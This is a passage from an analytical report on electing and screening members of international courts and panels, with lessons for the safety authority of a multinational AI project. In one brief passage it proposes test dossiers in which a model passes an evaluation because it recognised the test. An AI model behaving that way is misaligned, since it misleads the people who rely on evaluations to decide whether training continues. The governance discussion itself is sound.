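The real number could be as high as ten, because everyone who voted for Hmoud may also have voted for Lee. By the same calculation, at least nine Council members (11 + 13 − 15) and at least 84 of the 191 states that cast valid Assembly ballots (129 + 146 − 191) voted for both the British and French candidates. Those Council members were therefore willing to give two of the five seats to permanent members from Western Europe.

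The three Asian candidates, Lee, Hmoud and Paik, received 349 Assembly votes between them. If every state had supported only one of them, they would have received at most 191, leaving 158 extra votes. Each state that supported two of them added one extra vote, and each that supported all three added two, so at least 79 states must have voted for two or more. EJIL:Talk! took this to mean that there was no widespread reluctance to let Asia keep four judges, though it noted that states may simply have thought the candidates were good.

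Ibáñez Carranza received no votes in the Council, so even its two Latin American members did not vote for her. The Council has three African members, so at least seven of the ten votes for the African candidates in the second round came from other regions. The first-round Council votes for Okowa and Vázquez-Bermúdez add up to 15, the number of Council members, so it is possible that no member supported both.

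Secrecy would be weaker in a joint AI project with nine founding states. Suppose three governments promise to vote for a candidate who then receives no votes. The candidate's government knows that all three broke their word. If the candidate receives one vote, it knows that at least two did, and with so few suspects it may guess which. A small state that depended on the host for computing power might then vote as the host wished, despite the secret ballot.

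### Campaigning and vote trading

States commonly trade votes across UN elections. One state may vote for another's candidate for the Court in return for support in a different election, such as one for a seat on the Human Rights Council. Oyarzabal (2024) reports a widespread view that ICJ elections are overly politicised and that states pay only lip service to choosing judges on their qualifications. Because the bargains are usually private and the ballots secret, nobody can say how many votes are traded or whether trading has ever decided a result.

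Public nominations predict the secret votes poorly. Akande had the most nominations in 2026 but came third in both organs, while Lee had ten fewer and finished first in the Assembly. A nomination also does not commit a state's vote. South Africa's group, for example, nominated both Okowa and Jalloh for the single seat in the 2025 by-election.

That by-election shows why governments compete so hard for individual votes. In the second round Jalloh had eight Council votes, enough for a majority there, while Okowa had six and Nigeria's Taoheed Olufemi Elias had one. Okowa led in the Assembly with 91 votes to Jalloh's 66, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Elects Phoebe Okowa of Kenya to International Court of Justice*. Elias withdrew, and Okowa eventually won the Council by eight votes to seven. His one supporter could have raised her total only to seven, so at least one member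 must have switched from Jalloh to Okowa. It is not public whether argument, pressure or a favour changed that member's mind.

A seat also brings prestige at home. Kenya's president, William Ruto, called Okowa's re-election in 2026 "a moment of great pride for Kenya", allAfrica reported. Neither his pride nor the campaign means that she will favour Kenya as a judge, and only a study of judges' votes can show whether they favour their own countries. But a judge who wants a second nine-year term may have a reason to keep the support of the government that campaigned for the first.

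Vote trading can reasonably be defended because it lets a state that cares little about one post help a state that cares a great deal, which can leave both better off. This argument is weaker for a safety authority, because the government most eager for a seat may be the one that most wants the training run to continue. An AI project would also give governments more to trade, such as computing time, construction contracts and early access to the model. The project could reduce the temptation to trade votes by electing members well before it negotiated these benefits, though governments could still promise future benefits in return for votes.

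### Whether broad majorities filter out extreme candidates

Defenders of the system can concede that it is political and still argue that it produces moderate judges, because governments have reason to nominate people whom most states can accept. The double majority adds to that pressure, since a candidate whom only the great powers like will fail in the Assembly, and every candidate also needs enough support in the Council. The 2026 results partly fit this account. Vázquez-Bermúdez had a Council majority but only 73 Assembly votes, Okowa had an Assembly majority but not a Council one, and neither could win until more states supported them.

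It is harder to tell what criteria the voters were applying. Gevorgian lost in 2023, while Russia was at war with Ukraine. He had also been one of two judges to vote against the Court's 2022 order that Russia suspend its military operations. States may have rejected him because of his judgement or because of Russia's invasion, and the ballots don't show which. In the 2026 race for the last seat, the losing candidates were not obviously extreme. Vázquez-Bermúdez was a member of the UN's International Law Commission and was leading its work on the general principles of law. He probably lost more because of his rivals' alliances than because of his views.

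The voters also had few candidates to choose from. Nine stood for five seats in both 2023 and 2026, and eight stood in 2020. If governments have already removed the nationals they find inconvenient, a large majority can only choose among those who remain.

A majority rule also doesn't guarantee wide agreement. Suppose 20 states elect all nine members of a safety authority at once, and each state can vote for nine candidates. Eleven allied states could agree on a list and fill every seat, even if the other nine opposed every name on it. Requiring a second majority among the main contributors would prevent this only if some of them were outside the alliance.

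Another weakness is that no independent body checks whether nominees meet the minimum standard of competence in Article 2, or ranks those who do. The Court can manage without such checks because most countries have experienced international lawyers, so the political bargaining is usually over candidates who could do the job. An AI safety authority could not assume its candidates would be competent, because too few people can evaluate frontier AI.

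The filter could also remove the wrong people. All the voters in a joint AI project would be governments that had paid to have the model built. Nearly all of them would see a candidate who thought most training runs should stop as extreme, but they might see one who thought almost none should stop as merely optimistic, and that candidate could win a comfortable majority in both chambers.

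## How far members favour their own state

ICJ judges' votes are public, because each ruling names the judges in the majority. Researchers can therefore measure home-state bias by comparing the votes of judges whose home state is a party to a case with the votes of colleagues who have no tie to either side.

### Judges with a state in the case

*Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (Posner and de Figueiredo, 2005) examined how judges voted in cases from 1946 to 2004. Judges with no tie to a party voted for it about half the time. Judges voted for a party 85 to 90 percent of the time when it was their home state or had appointed them. They also tended to favour states about as rich as their own. There was weaker evidence that they favoured states with a similar political system, language or religion, and little or none that region or military alliances mattered.

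Ma and Guo (2017), in *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges*, repeated the exercise for 2005 to 2016. The judges voted on the substance of the dispute in 18 cases from that period. Ma and Guo reduced each judge's votes in a case to a single vote for either the applicant (the state that brought the case) or the respondent. This produced 270 votes but hid cases in which a judge supported each side on different points.

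| | Voted for the applicant | Voted for the respondent |
|---|---|---|
| Judges with a tie to that party | 15 of 17 (88%) | 16 of 18 (89%) |
| Judges with a tie to neither party | 119 of 235 (51%) | 116 of 235 (49%) |

The gap is close to 40 percentage points, as large as in the earlier period. But 33 of the 35 judges with a tie were ad hoc judges, and only two were regular members of the Court. A state with no national on the Court may appoint an ad hoc judge for a single case, who votes like any other judge. The rule dates from 1920, when a committee of jurists was drafting the statute of the ICJ's predecessor. The committee thought it unequal for only one of two parties to have a judge of its own nationality. Lord Phillimore, a member of the committee, wanted national judges both to protect the parties' interests and to explain matters that foreigners might misunderstand. Some partiality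 was thus part of the design, and 29 of the 33 ad hoc judges voted for the state that had appointed them.

In all four exceptions, the judges were unanimous on the main claims. In 2008, for example, Gilbert Guillaume, whom France had appointed, joined 15 colleagues in finding that France had breached a treaty with Djibouti. When both parties have a judge, a unanimous ruling requires one of the two to vote against their own side. Whenever the judges disagreed, every judge with a tie to a party supported that party. The 88 percent figure therefore understates how reliably these judges supported their own side when the court was divided.

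Regular judges seem to favour their own states less than ad hoc judges do. Ma and Guo cite a study by Il Ro Suh of the ICJ and its predecessor from 1922 to 1967, in which about 91 percent of ad hoc judges but only about 70 percent of regular judges voted for their governments' positions. A government appoints an ad hoc judge after the dispute has arisen, so it can look for a lawyer who already accepts its argument. Regular judges are elected by many states, usually years before the dispute. Members of a safety authority would be more like regular judges, because states would choose them before anyone knew which training runs would lead to disputes. An estimate of 88 percent is therefore probably too high for them. Suh's 70 percent may be closer, although it comes from cases more than half a century old.

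Judges' votes for their own states have also decided few cases at the ICJ, partly because so many judges hear each case. When the Court rejected Croatia's genocide claim against Serbia in 2015, Croatia's ad hoc judge was one of only two dissenters among 17 judges. In 2014, the Court ruled against Japanese whaling in the Antarctic by 12 votes to four. Japan's Hisashi Owada voted for Japan, but so did the judges from France, Morocco and Somalia. Since three judges from other countries read the law the same way, Owada's vote may also have reflected his honest reading of it.

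Some scholars would let ad hoc judges speak but not vote. Ma and Guo object that the other judges would then pay them less attention, which would defeat the purpose of having them. Under another proposal, each state would file a list of three candidates before any dispute arises, and the Court's registry would call the first one available. A safety authority that needed substitutes could use the same method, so that no government could pick someone to suit a particular test result.

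### Friends and rivals of the home state

A single loyal member is easier to outvote than a group of members from allied states, so it matters whether judges also favour their own state's allies. Studies of the ICJ disagree about this. Ma and Guo found no sign that judges favoured states with similar wealth or political systems. Their results for language were mixed, as judges without a direct tie backed respondents that shared their country's main language in 11 of 14 votes, but such applicants in only seven of 16. These numbers are very small, and Posner and de Figueiredo had four to five times as much data, so Ma and Guo's later study could easily have missed a modest effect.

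Dyevre (2025), in *Decision Making on the World Court*, used the judges' non-unanimous votes up to January 2023 to place them on a scale, with judges who often voted together close to one another. He then compared these positions with earlier researchers' estimates of states' positions, based on votes in the UN General Assembly. The main division in both the Court and the Assembly was between more and less pro-Western positions. Judges disagreed more often when their home states' positions in the Assembly were further apart, and judges from pro-Western states were less likely to support anti-Western parties. *Birds of a Feather*, a dissertation on the ICJ's votes from 1946 to 2015, also found that judges from states with regional or military ties voted closely together.

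Both findings conflict with Posner and de Figueiredo's weak results on alliances. One reason may be that a judge can vote like the judges from allied countries without favouring an allied country that is a party to the case, and few cases involve an ally against a rival. Dyevre left out unanimous votes because they don't show which judges are closest to each other. His results therefore cover only votes on which the judges disagreed, which makes the Court look more polarised than its full record would.

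Evidence from the European Court of Human Rights is more reassuring. In a 2008 study of its judges' dissents, Erik Voeten found that judges were somewhat biased towards their home state when it was a party, and linked this to insecurity about their careers. The court moved to single terms in 2010. He found no general tendency to favour geopolitical friends or punish rivals. Judges differed mainly in how much freedom they thought any government should have. However, he warned that geopolitics might matter more in courts that settle disputes between states, whereas most Strasbourg cases are between an individual and a government. A vote to stop a training run would change what several rival states gain from the project, so the ICJ is probably the better guide to a safety authority.

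### The lottery at the WTO

Studies of the ICJ share a weakness because governments partly control which judges sit. The WTO's Appellate Body assigned three of its seven members to each appeal by lottery, without regard to nationality. Some American appeals therefore went to a group with an American member and others to a group without one, which created a natural experiment.

Arias (2023), in *Impartiality & US Influence in International Trade Courts*, examined 1,327 rulings on individual claims by the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body. He scored the three members hearing each appeal +1 if they included a national of the appealing state but none from its opponent, −1 in the opposite case and 0 otherwise. Each step up this scale raised the chance that a claim succeeded by 8 to 12 percentage points, compared with an average success rate of 26 percent. The effect came from American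 appeals. When the United States appealed, the Appellate Body accepted 40 percent of the claims it decided if an American was sitting and less than 15 percent if not. Arias found no such bias for other countries, including those of the European Union.

Pauwelyn and Pelc (2025), in *Are WTO rulings biased?*, used the same lottery and found no systematic national bias. An earlier draft with the same design and conclusions, *Can Judicial Norms Protect Against Political Pressure?* (2021), gives detailed figures on the share of findings that favoured the complainant, the state that originally brought the dispute.

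| Defending party | No national among the three members | A national among the three members |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 72% (127 disputes) | 62% (50 disputes) |
| United States | 70% (41 disputes) | 65% (31 disputes) |
| European Union | 72% (15 disputes) | 44% (13 disputes) |

In every row, the defending party did better when one of its nationals was among the members. But the gaps for all defenders and for the United States were small enough to be due to chance, and the European gap was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for the subject of the dispute and the ruling under appeal.

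These results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. The draft's margins of error for all defenders range from a 3-point disadvantage to a 22-point advantage for the home state, which includes Arias's estimate. Arias also counted every claim, so a dispute with 50 claims weighed 50 times as much as a dispute with one, while the draft's main analysis counted each dispute once. This cannot fully explain the different results, because the draft's results stayed the same when claims were counted instead. An average advantage of about ten points fits both sets of data. It is less certain that the advantage is mainly American, since the largest raw gap in the draft is European.

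The draft did find bias where a member stood out from the others. When the member chairing the three came from the defending state, the share of findings for the complainant fell by 29 percent. The odds of a dissent were more than five times as high when any of the three came from the defending state. The proposed explanation is that governments find it harder to blame one member for a joint decision. For its first decade the Appellate Body issued no real dissents, so a member could tell an unhappy government that the custom was to agree. Once dissents began in 2005, governments could expect their own nationals to write them. In 2011 the United States declined to reappoint its national, Jennifer Hillman. Arias argues that this was probably because she had not dissented often or forcefully enough.

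This evidence is weaker than it looks from the ratios, because members wrote separate opinions in only eight cases. A chair may also have more say over the ruling than the other two members. If so, the same bias would have more effect in a chair, even without extra pressure from their home state.

If exposure does increase bias, a safety authority should publish its decisions and reasons but not the members' individual votes. Requiring unanimity as well would probably be impractical, because the authority would have nine members and perhaps only days to decide. Julio Lacarte-Muró, the Appellate Body's first chair, recalled that three members once needed a week of talks in corridors to agree on wording. Anonymity would also be imperfect, since people in Geneva's trade circles speculated about who had written the Appellate Body's unsigned dissents.

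### Four explanations for a loyal vote

A voting record cannot show whether members sided with their home state because of how they were selected, career incentives, a shared outlook or better knowledge of that state's case. Other evidence can help distinguish these causes.

Better knowledge of a party may explain some of the gap among ad hoc judges, but it cannot explain most of it. An ad hoc judge can notice when colleagues have misunderstood a party's argument. But someone who knows a country well should also see weaknesses that outsiders miss, and should sometimes vote against it while others are still persuaded. In Ma and Guo's 18 cases, judges with a tie to a party voted against it only when every other judge did. Better knowledge might explain more in a safety authority whose host-state member had worked in the laboratory. The authority could test this by checking whether that member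 ever reported faults that outsiders had overlooked.

Career incentives should have most effect while a member still hopes for another term. Arias found that the Appellate Body accepted 40 percent of the claims in American appeals heard by an American in a first term, and 28 percent when the American was in a last term. This is consistent with members trying to win reappointment, but only a handful of Americans ever served, so the difference could come from their personalities or the cases they happened to get. Merit Janow, one of the Americans who served, wrote that she had no contact with the US government during her service and that officials avoided even long pleasantries with her at cocktail parties. Her account makes direct instructions unlikely, but a member could still favour their own state in the hope of reappointment without discussing it with anyone.

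The lottery cannot rule out a selection effect, because governments had already chosen the seven members from whom it drew for each appeal. Puig and Strezhnev removed this effect in the experiment on arbitrators that Larsson and colleagues describe. They gave arbitration professionals an invented dispute and randomly varied which side had supposedly appointed them. No party had picked the participants for their opinions, and none could reward them with another appointment, yet they still favoured their supposed appointer.

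It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to a public body. The arbitrators were responding to a written scenario, and in real cases arbitrators know that one party to the dispute appointed them. A member whom one government nominates and twenty others elect may feel less obliged to the nominating government. The experiment does suggest that a government would gain less goodwill from a member if someone else made the appointment, even if the same person got the job.

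Outlook is the hardest explanation to test, because nobody can assign a person's upbringing at random. Dyevre's results would look much the same whether judges had absorbed their countries' views of the world or governments had picked judges who shared them. Ma and Guo argue that such influence need not be unfair, because a judge who picks the legally plausible answer that training and culture make most persuasive is using discretion that every legal system allows. They also point out that voting patterns cannot show conscious bias, and that their data do not prove the Court would have decided more impartially without these influences.

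The defence that judges sincerely share their own state's outlook excuses the judge better than the institution, since a state can still lose a case because two judges shared its opponent's outlook. The defence is also weaker for a safety authority, because the question of whether a model is dangerous has a right answer even when nobody yet knows it. If later events show that members were wrong to let a run continue, the project could record whose votes had missed the danger. But this record would be one-sided, because it may never become clear whether a run that the authority stopped was dangerous. A member who always voted to stop would therefore rarely be proved wrong.

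### One partial vote among nine

Even a strong personal bias may have a modest effect on what a group decides. Suppose the host state wants a run to continue and its national is one of the nine members. The evidence is so ambiguous that each of the other eight is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the rest. Their votes can fall in 2⁸ = 256 equally likely ways. In 70 of them the eight split 4–4, which is about 27 percent, and only then does the host's national decide the result. In another 93 at least five of the eight vote to continue, so the run continues anyway. If *p* is the probability that the host's national votes to continue, then:

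chance that the run continues = 93/256 + *p* × 70/256

If a member is as likely as not to vote for their own state (*p* = 50 percent), that state has a 50 percent chance of a favourable decision. Raising *p* by 37.5 points to 87.5 percent, roughly the rate for ICJ judges with a tie to a party, increases that chance by only about ten points, to 60 percent. At Suh's figure of 70 percent for regular judges, the chance is 55 percent. At 60 percent, a lean of ten points that is about the size of the average effect at the WTO, it is 53 percent.

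Partial members can cancel or reinforce one another's influence. In the next table, each partial member votes for the preferred outcome 87.5 percent of the time, and the others are still equally likely to vote either way.

| Partial members | Chance that the run continues |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| One for continuing | 60% |
| One for continuing, one for stopping | 50% |
| Two for continuing | 71% |
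| Two for continuing, one for stopping | 61% |
| Three for continuing | 80% |

Two opposed members vote on different sides 78 percent of the time, which leaves the decision to the other seven. When they agree, they are as likely to agree on stopping as on continuing, so they do not favour either result. The ICJ gets this balance almost automatically, because a dispute has two sides and each may have a judge. Both did in 17 of Ma and Guo's 18 cases. A training run has no such pair of sides, so the host and two allies that share its profits might all want to continue, while a state that would rather stop has no member. Three members who lean the same way have about three times the effect of one, and if Dyevre is right about the ICJ, members from allied states could lean the same way without anyone arranging it.

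Relaxing the assumption that the other members vote independently can also change the answer in either direction. All of them will see the same test results. Suppose half of all results make each of the eight 80 percent likely to vote to stop, and the other half make each 80 percent likely to vote to continue. Before anyone sees the results, each member is still equally likely to vote either way. But the eight now tend to vote the same way as each other, and they split 4–4 less than 5 percent of the time. The host's national then raises the chance of continuing only from 50 to about 52 percent. Clear evidence therefore protects well against a single partial member.

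Persuasion has the opposite effect. *Motivations of individual judges and how they act as a group* cautions that judges deliberate and form coalitions, so a committed national judge may sway the court toward what the home state wants. If one of the eight otherwise neutral colleagues always copies the host's national, the chance that the run continues rises from 60 to 71 percent, the same as with two partial members. With two such followers, it rises to 79 percent.

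The host state's member could sway colleagues more easily on an authority than on a court whose judges are all trained lawyers, because some members might rely on that person to interpret a test. As a simple precaution, members could study the results alone and record a provisional vote before discussing them. If five were ready to stop the run and only three still were after the host state's member spoke, they would at least have a reason to ask why two had changed their minds.

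## Expert panels that screen governments' nominees

Unlike the ICJ, several international courts have expert panels that screen nominees. The panels differ in how much they learn about a nominee and in what happens when a government ignores their advice.

### Four ways to screen

For each vacancy on the EU's Court of Justice, or on the General Court below it, one government nominates a candidate and all the governments jointly make the appointment. In *Looking Ahead*, a speech he gave as president of the EU's screening panel, Rosas (2025) recalled that governments used to endorse one another's choices almost automatically. When Finland nominated him as a judge in 2001, he was surprised that nobody at EU level vetted him. Article 255 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union created the panel, which started work in 2010.

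According to the Article 255 Panel's *Seventh Activity Report* (2022), the government gives the seven-member panel its reasons for choosing the nominee and describes any national selection procedure. The nominee supplies a CV on a standard form, up to three publications and written accounts of one to three complex cases they have handled. After a ten-minute presentation, the panel questions the nominee in private for 50 minutes. It considers legal ability, experience, aptitude for a judge's work, languages, teamwork in an international setting, and independence and integrity. A clear failing in any one of these can be enough for a negative opinion. The panel adopts its opinion the same day and sends it, with reasons, only to the governments.

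Each member state of the Council of Europe proposes three candidates for its seat on the European Court of Human Rights. A panel of seven experts reads their CVs and can send the government written questions, but it does not interview the candidates. At least five panel members must agree on whether a candidate meets the minimum standard. A committee of the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, which is made up of members of national parliaments, then interviews the candidates, and the Assembly elects one. The Assembly refuses to consider a list if the government has not consulted the panel.

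At the International Criminal Court (ICC), an Advisory Committee on Nominations interviews the candidates and publishes an assessment of their suitability, according to the Coalition for the ICC's *Expert panel reports on ICC judicial candidates*. The member states then vote, under rules that require minimum numbers of votes for under-represented groups. The committee cannot remove anyone from the ballot, so its influence depends on whether voters read the report and care about it.

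The Caribbean Court of Justice goes furthest in limiting governments' role in choosing judges. Its Regional Judicial and Legal Services Commission, chaired by the court's president, selects the judges by majority vote instead of screening governments' nominees. Governments appoint only the president, on the commission's recommendation.

| Court | Who chooses the screeners | Who sees the assessment | Who makes the final choice |
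|---|---|---|---|
| EU courts | Governments, on a proposal from the president of the Court of Justice | All EU governments | Governments, unanimously |
| European Court of Human Rights | Governments | The nominating government and the Assembly | Parliamentary Assembly |
| International Criminal Court | Member states | The public | Member states, by vote |
| Caribbean Court of Justice | Mainly legal, academic and civic bodies | The commission itself | The commission |

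### What the rejections show

By the end of February 2026 the EU panel had given 313 opinions on judges and on advocates-general, who advise the Court of Justice. The Article 255 Panel's *Committee 255 Work* reports 36 negative opinions, all on people seeking a first term, or 22 percent of the 163 opinions on such nominees. The panel has opposed none of the 150 reappointments it has considered. According to Rosas, a government that received a negative opinion always withdrew its nominee and later proposed someone else.

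The record suggests that the panel does influence who joins the court. Because each government offers only one name, a negative opinion that the other governments respect leaves the seat unfilled until the nominating government finds someone better. Kowalski (2025), in *Implications of ECtHR and CJEU Judge Appointment Procedures for Judicial Status*, argues instead that the panel has no real influence, because its opinions are not binding and governments don't put forward more than one candidate.

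Governments have followed the Strasbourg panel's advice less consistently. The Advisory Panel of Experts' *Sixth activity report for the attention of the Committee of Ministers* (2025) covers the three years to June 2025, in which the panel assessed 73 candidates and judged 12 of them unqualified. Governments replaced at least five of the 12. Four governments sent the Assembly lists that still included candidates the panel had found unqualified, and the Assembly rejected all four lists. Between 2019 and late 2022, three governments had kept candidates the panel opposed, and the Assembly accepted one of those lists. The panel's advice is therefore effective mainly when the Assembly backs it. The Assembly's committee also makes its own assessments, and in the two years to December 2024 it turned down four candidates whom the panel had approved.

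This scoring method does not work for the other two models, because the ICC committee cannot make a government withdraw a nominee and the Caribbean commission picks from its own candidates.

The share of negative opinions is a poor measure of a panel's quality, because a government that expects a rejection may never propose a weak candidate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments nominate 100 people, 30 of them unqualified, and the panel rejects 24 of those 30. Governments respond by replacing 20 of the 30 with qualified people. An equally careful panel now rejects eight of the remaining ten. A careless panel that rejected only eight of the original 30 would have the same share of negative opinions, but it would let 22 unqualified people through instead of two.

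The rate at which the EU panel opposes new nominees has hardly changed. It opposed seven of 32 between 2010 and 2013, and eight of 33 in the four years to February 2026. Governments may have learned little, or the panel may have become stricter as nominees improved. The numbers are also too small to rule out a moderate change.

Governments seem to have adapted. Since 2016, 17 EU states have told the panel that they always advertise vacancies openly, and ten have a national selection body with a majority of independent, qualified members. The Strasbourg panel believes that candidates have improved partly because of its work, though it has an interest in that conclusion. Larsson and colleagues found in 2019 that researchers had done little to test the causal effects of screening. The best evidence is the contrast with the EU's earlier practice, when governments accepted nearly every nominee.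 They now turn away more than one newcomer in five, and most of the 36 rejected nominees would probably have become judges without the EU panel.

### People no government names

Most panels can reject nominees but not replace them. If a government passes over an excellent lawyer for a mediocre but adequate one, the panel has no grounds to object. The Advisory Panel of Experts calls this its "blind spot". It often cannot tell why seemingly excellent people did not apply or did not make the list, and it does not rule out that politics was sometimes the reason.

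Some of the cases it describes, without naming the states, show how a government can narrow the field. In one country, officials from the president's office conducted the only interviews. In another, interviewers asked applicants about past political demonstrations, and these questions could have been used to screen them for their opinions. A third introduced a rule against dual nationals, which excluded experienced people who could have applied in earlier rounds. The panel objected, but the Assembly went ahead with the election. A similar rule in an AI project would exclude many of the researchers who have moved between countries, and they may be the least attached to any one government.

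The Strasbourg panel has also examined how governments choose their three candidates. It had concerns about at least 15 of the 35 lists it received in the latest period. In one case it gave a negative opinion partly because rejected applicants seemed to have much better experience than those the government had chosen. After criticism, another state moved the selection from ministers and officials to an independent group and advertised the post again. The Assembly can also act on such findings. Kowalski reports that it rejected Poland's list in 2021 because the national procedure fell short of its standards.

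A government can also get rid of a good judge by not renominating them. The Article 255 Panel once received a new nominee to replace a judge who had served less than five months and had proved fit for the job. The panel warned all the governments that dropping such a judge could damage the court's independence, but it had no power to insist on a reappointment. The new nominee eventually withdrew.

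Screening is even less effective against loyalty to a government. The EU panel admits that independence and integrity are hard to judge from a file and a hearing. The Strasbourg panel normally has to presume good character. In the latest three-year period, it found serious, objective doubts about candidates' independence from the government nominating them only once. It relied partly on well-known public facts in that case, so a well-qualified candidate who kept such loyalty hidden would pass.

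This limit lowers the nine-member authority's chance of stopping a dangerous run. Suppose two loyalists always vote to continue. If better screening raises each of the other members' chance of recognising the danger from 60 to 70 percent, the chance of a stop rises from 42 to 65 percent. Replacing the two loyalists with equally able independent members would then raise it to 90 percent. A screening panel can deliver most of the first improvement but little of the second.

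### Secret opinions and familiar faces

Critics object that the EU panel decides people's careers in secret. *Opinions of the 255 Committee on the suitability of the candidates*, a law professor's request for access to the panel's opinions, pointed out that some nominees had reportedly failed for having too few years of experience, although the treaty sets no minimum. The panel expects about 20 years of high-level work for the Court of Justice and 12 to 15 for the General Court, and makes exceptions for extraordinary ability. Without access to the opinions, outsiders cannot check whether it makes those exceptions fairly.

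The panel replies that publishing its opinions would invade nominees' privacy and make its members less frank. The European Ombudsman accepted this, according to *C-119/23, Valančius*, a commentary from EIPA, a European institute of public administration. The panel publishes its criteria and statistics, and it sends its opinions to all 27 governments, so the nominating government cannot hide a negative one. This is a reasonable answer on enforcement but a weaker one on consistency, because governments that want their own nominees to pass have little reason to complain when the panel is too lenient with someone else's.

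Publishing a panel's criticism of nominees could put off good candidates, and a published report is only as reliable as the information the panel receives. International Justice Monitor's *Electing the Next ICC Judges* found one of the ICC committee's reports clearly better than its predecessors, but noted that civil society groups had only a week to send the committee information, so it may have missed failings that were well known in candidates' own countries. An AI project could publish its criteria and anonymised reasons, and give the full opinion to the nominee and every participating government.

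A second worry is that professionals will choose people like themselves. Some critics accuse the EU panel of building a closed circle of EU-law enthusiasts. Rosas answers that current or former national judges have always held a majority on it, and that the people it approves have varied backgrounds. The panel also says it accepts generalists who can reason well about EU law. But Rosas is a former judge of the Court of Justice, as was his predecessor as panel president, and the court's sitting president proposes the panel's members. Four of the seven screeners who served together in Strasbourg from July 2023 were former judges of the Strasbourg court. The Assembly makes the final choice there, which limits the profession's influence. *Judicial self government and the sui generis case of the European Court* calls the judges' part in selection there "at best 'embryonic'".

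The danger would be greater in AI safety because the field is small. Screeners from two or three laboratories might treat agreement with those laboratories' methods as a sign of competence, and reject the nominee most likely to notice a fault in those methods. Adding people who have made safety decisions in aviation or medicine would help, as long as enough members of the panel could still follow the technical evidence.

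When governments appoint the people who check their nominees, they could choose lenient screeners, or the screeners could pass one another's compatriots as a favour. The EU panel's steady flow of negative opinions suggests that this has not happened there on a large scale. Governments appoint that panel together and for four years at a time, usually before they know which nominees it will see. The decision appointing the current members, published on EUR-Lex, also takes account of geographical balance. Strasbourg also requires screeners to withdraw when the panel discusses their own country, except to supply facts. These safeguards would protect a joint AI project with nine states less well, because a seven-member panel could include nationals of nearly all of them and everyone would soon know whose nominee came next. Scientific academies or the heads of national safety institutes from outside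 the project could appoint some of the screeners instead.

### Testing candidates for a safety authority

The EU panel's case accounts would adapt well to AI safety. A nominee could describe two or three difficult evaluations, including one in which their first judgement was wrong. A rule requiring 20 years of senior experience would not work, because hardly anyone has evaluated frontier models for that long. Requiring years at a leading laboratory would favour the states that have one, especially the host state.

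The panel could also test judgement directly by giving every nominee the same safety dossiers, based on old test results whose explanation is now known. In one, a model passes because it has recognised the test. In another, a programming error produces an alarming score. Nominees would have a day to say whether to stop the run, how confident they were and what further test they wanted. Screeners could then compare their answers with what turned out to be true. Nominees who had worked on the original tests would need different dossiers, and the panel would have to keep writing new ones to prevent coaching.

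The panel could use the same exercise to look for home-state bias by changing the laboratory's location at random, so that some dossiers seemed to come from the nominee's own country. This could measure the average bias of a large group of experts, or expose an extreme case, but it could not clear an individual, because distinguishing a nominee who votes to continue in 60 percent of home-state cases from one who does so in 50 percent would take several hundred dossiers of each kind.

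Financial ties are much easier to check. Nominees could disclose shares, options, deferred pay, consulting work and any promise of a job from a developer, with supporting documents for each. The panel could require them to sell the shares and end the contracts before taking office. Panel members should meet the same conditions. The Strasbourg panel relies on CVs and governments' answers, which would not be enough here, so an AI panel would need the power to demand records from nominees and developers.

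The panel would also have to decide how lenient to be with small states. In Strasbourg, screeners sometimes give a borderline candidate the benefit of the doubt if the country has few lawyers to choose from. A court with dozens of judges can still function with a weak one, but in a body of nine the same leniency would sacrifice technical merit for nationality balance, and few people would notice because the panel's opinion would be confidential. It would be better to set one pass mark for everyone and let a small state nominate a foreigner if none of its own nationals reaches it.

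Screening by the EU panel took 82 days on average between late 2019 and early 2022, and the Strasbourg panel recently took about 46 days to reach a final opinion. One government's list for Strasbourg was more than four years late when the panel reported in November 2025. A government that wanted to keep the safety authority from stopping training runs could cause similar delays on purpose by nominating nobody, or by nominating one unqualified person after another. To limit such delays, each state could keep a second, already approved nominee in reserve, as a Council of Europe committee once suggested for Strasbourg. If a government missed its deadline or had two nominees rejected, an independent commission modelled on the Caribbean one could choose instead.

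## Open calls and scientific selection at the IPCC and the UN panel on AI

Screening panels can only consider the people governments nominate, but scientific bodies can often consider others, and sometimes appoint people no government has put forward. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for its 195 member states, has long chosen its authors from a wide pool of nominees. The UN used a more open method for the scientific panel on AI that it appointed in February 2026. Governments are more willing to let others choose the members of these two bodies because both write reports and have no power to stop anything.

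### How the IPCC picks its authors

The IPCC is a panel of government delegates, who elect a Bureau made up of a chair, vice-chairs and two co-chairs for each of three working groups. The Bureau selects the scientists who write the reports. Under the IPCC's procedures (2013), governments, observer organisations and the working groups' Bureau members can suggest experts. The Bureau may also pick people it knows only from their publications, so a government cannot keep a scientist out by leaving them off its list.

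Each team of authors should cover the range of scientific views, mix newcomers with people who have written for the IPCC before, and balance men and women. It should include at least one person from a developing country and normally two or more. There is no cap on any nationality. The Bureau must report to the governments on how far it met these aims, but the governments do not vote on individual authors. According to the IPCC's guidance for nominees, Bureau members mark their first and second preferences among the nominees, and a support unit turns these into a draft list.

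Governments still do much of the screening before the scientific selection begins. A scientist usually applies through a national focal point, often the environment ministry or the weather service, which forwards only some of the applications. *Order of Scientific Assessment* describes the forwarded names as a government-approved list. Many richer countries have staff who circulate the call to agencies and universities, and some convene expert committees to help choose. A government without such staff may not reach some of its best scientists.

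### Who is missing from the seventh assessment

For its seventh assessment, the IPCC (2025) appointed 664 experts from 3,771 nominees, or about 18 percent. Of those appointed, 51 percent come from developing countries or economies in transition, up from 44 percent in the previous assessment, and 46 percent are women, up from 33 percent. The Bureau achieved this without quotas, though it had a large pool and hundreds of places to fill.

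Tandon (2025), in *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, found that half the authors are citizens of global south countries but only 42 percent work there. That share is still a record. Europe has more than 200 authors, South America about 80 and Africa about 70. Africa has roughly a tenth of the authors but nearly a fifth of the world's people. IPCC scientists told Carbon Brief, the climate website that published the analysis, that experts from the south often find it easier to apply through a northern institution.

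The IPCC's special report on cities has a similar gap. The IPCC says that 54.6 percent of the report's 97 experts come from developing countries and economies in transition, but Carbon Brief's *IPCC's special report on cities is its first with majority women* reported that only 39 of them work at institutions in the global south. The two groups of countries are not identical, but that difference is unlikely to explain the whole 14-point gap.

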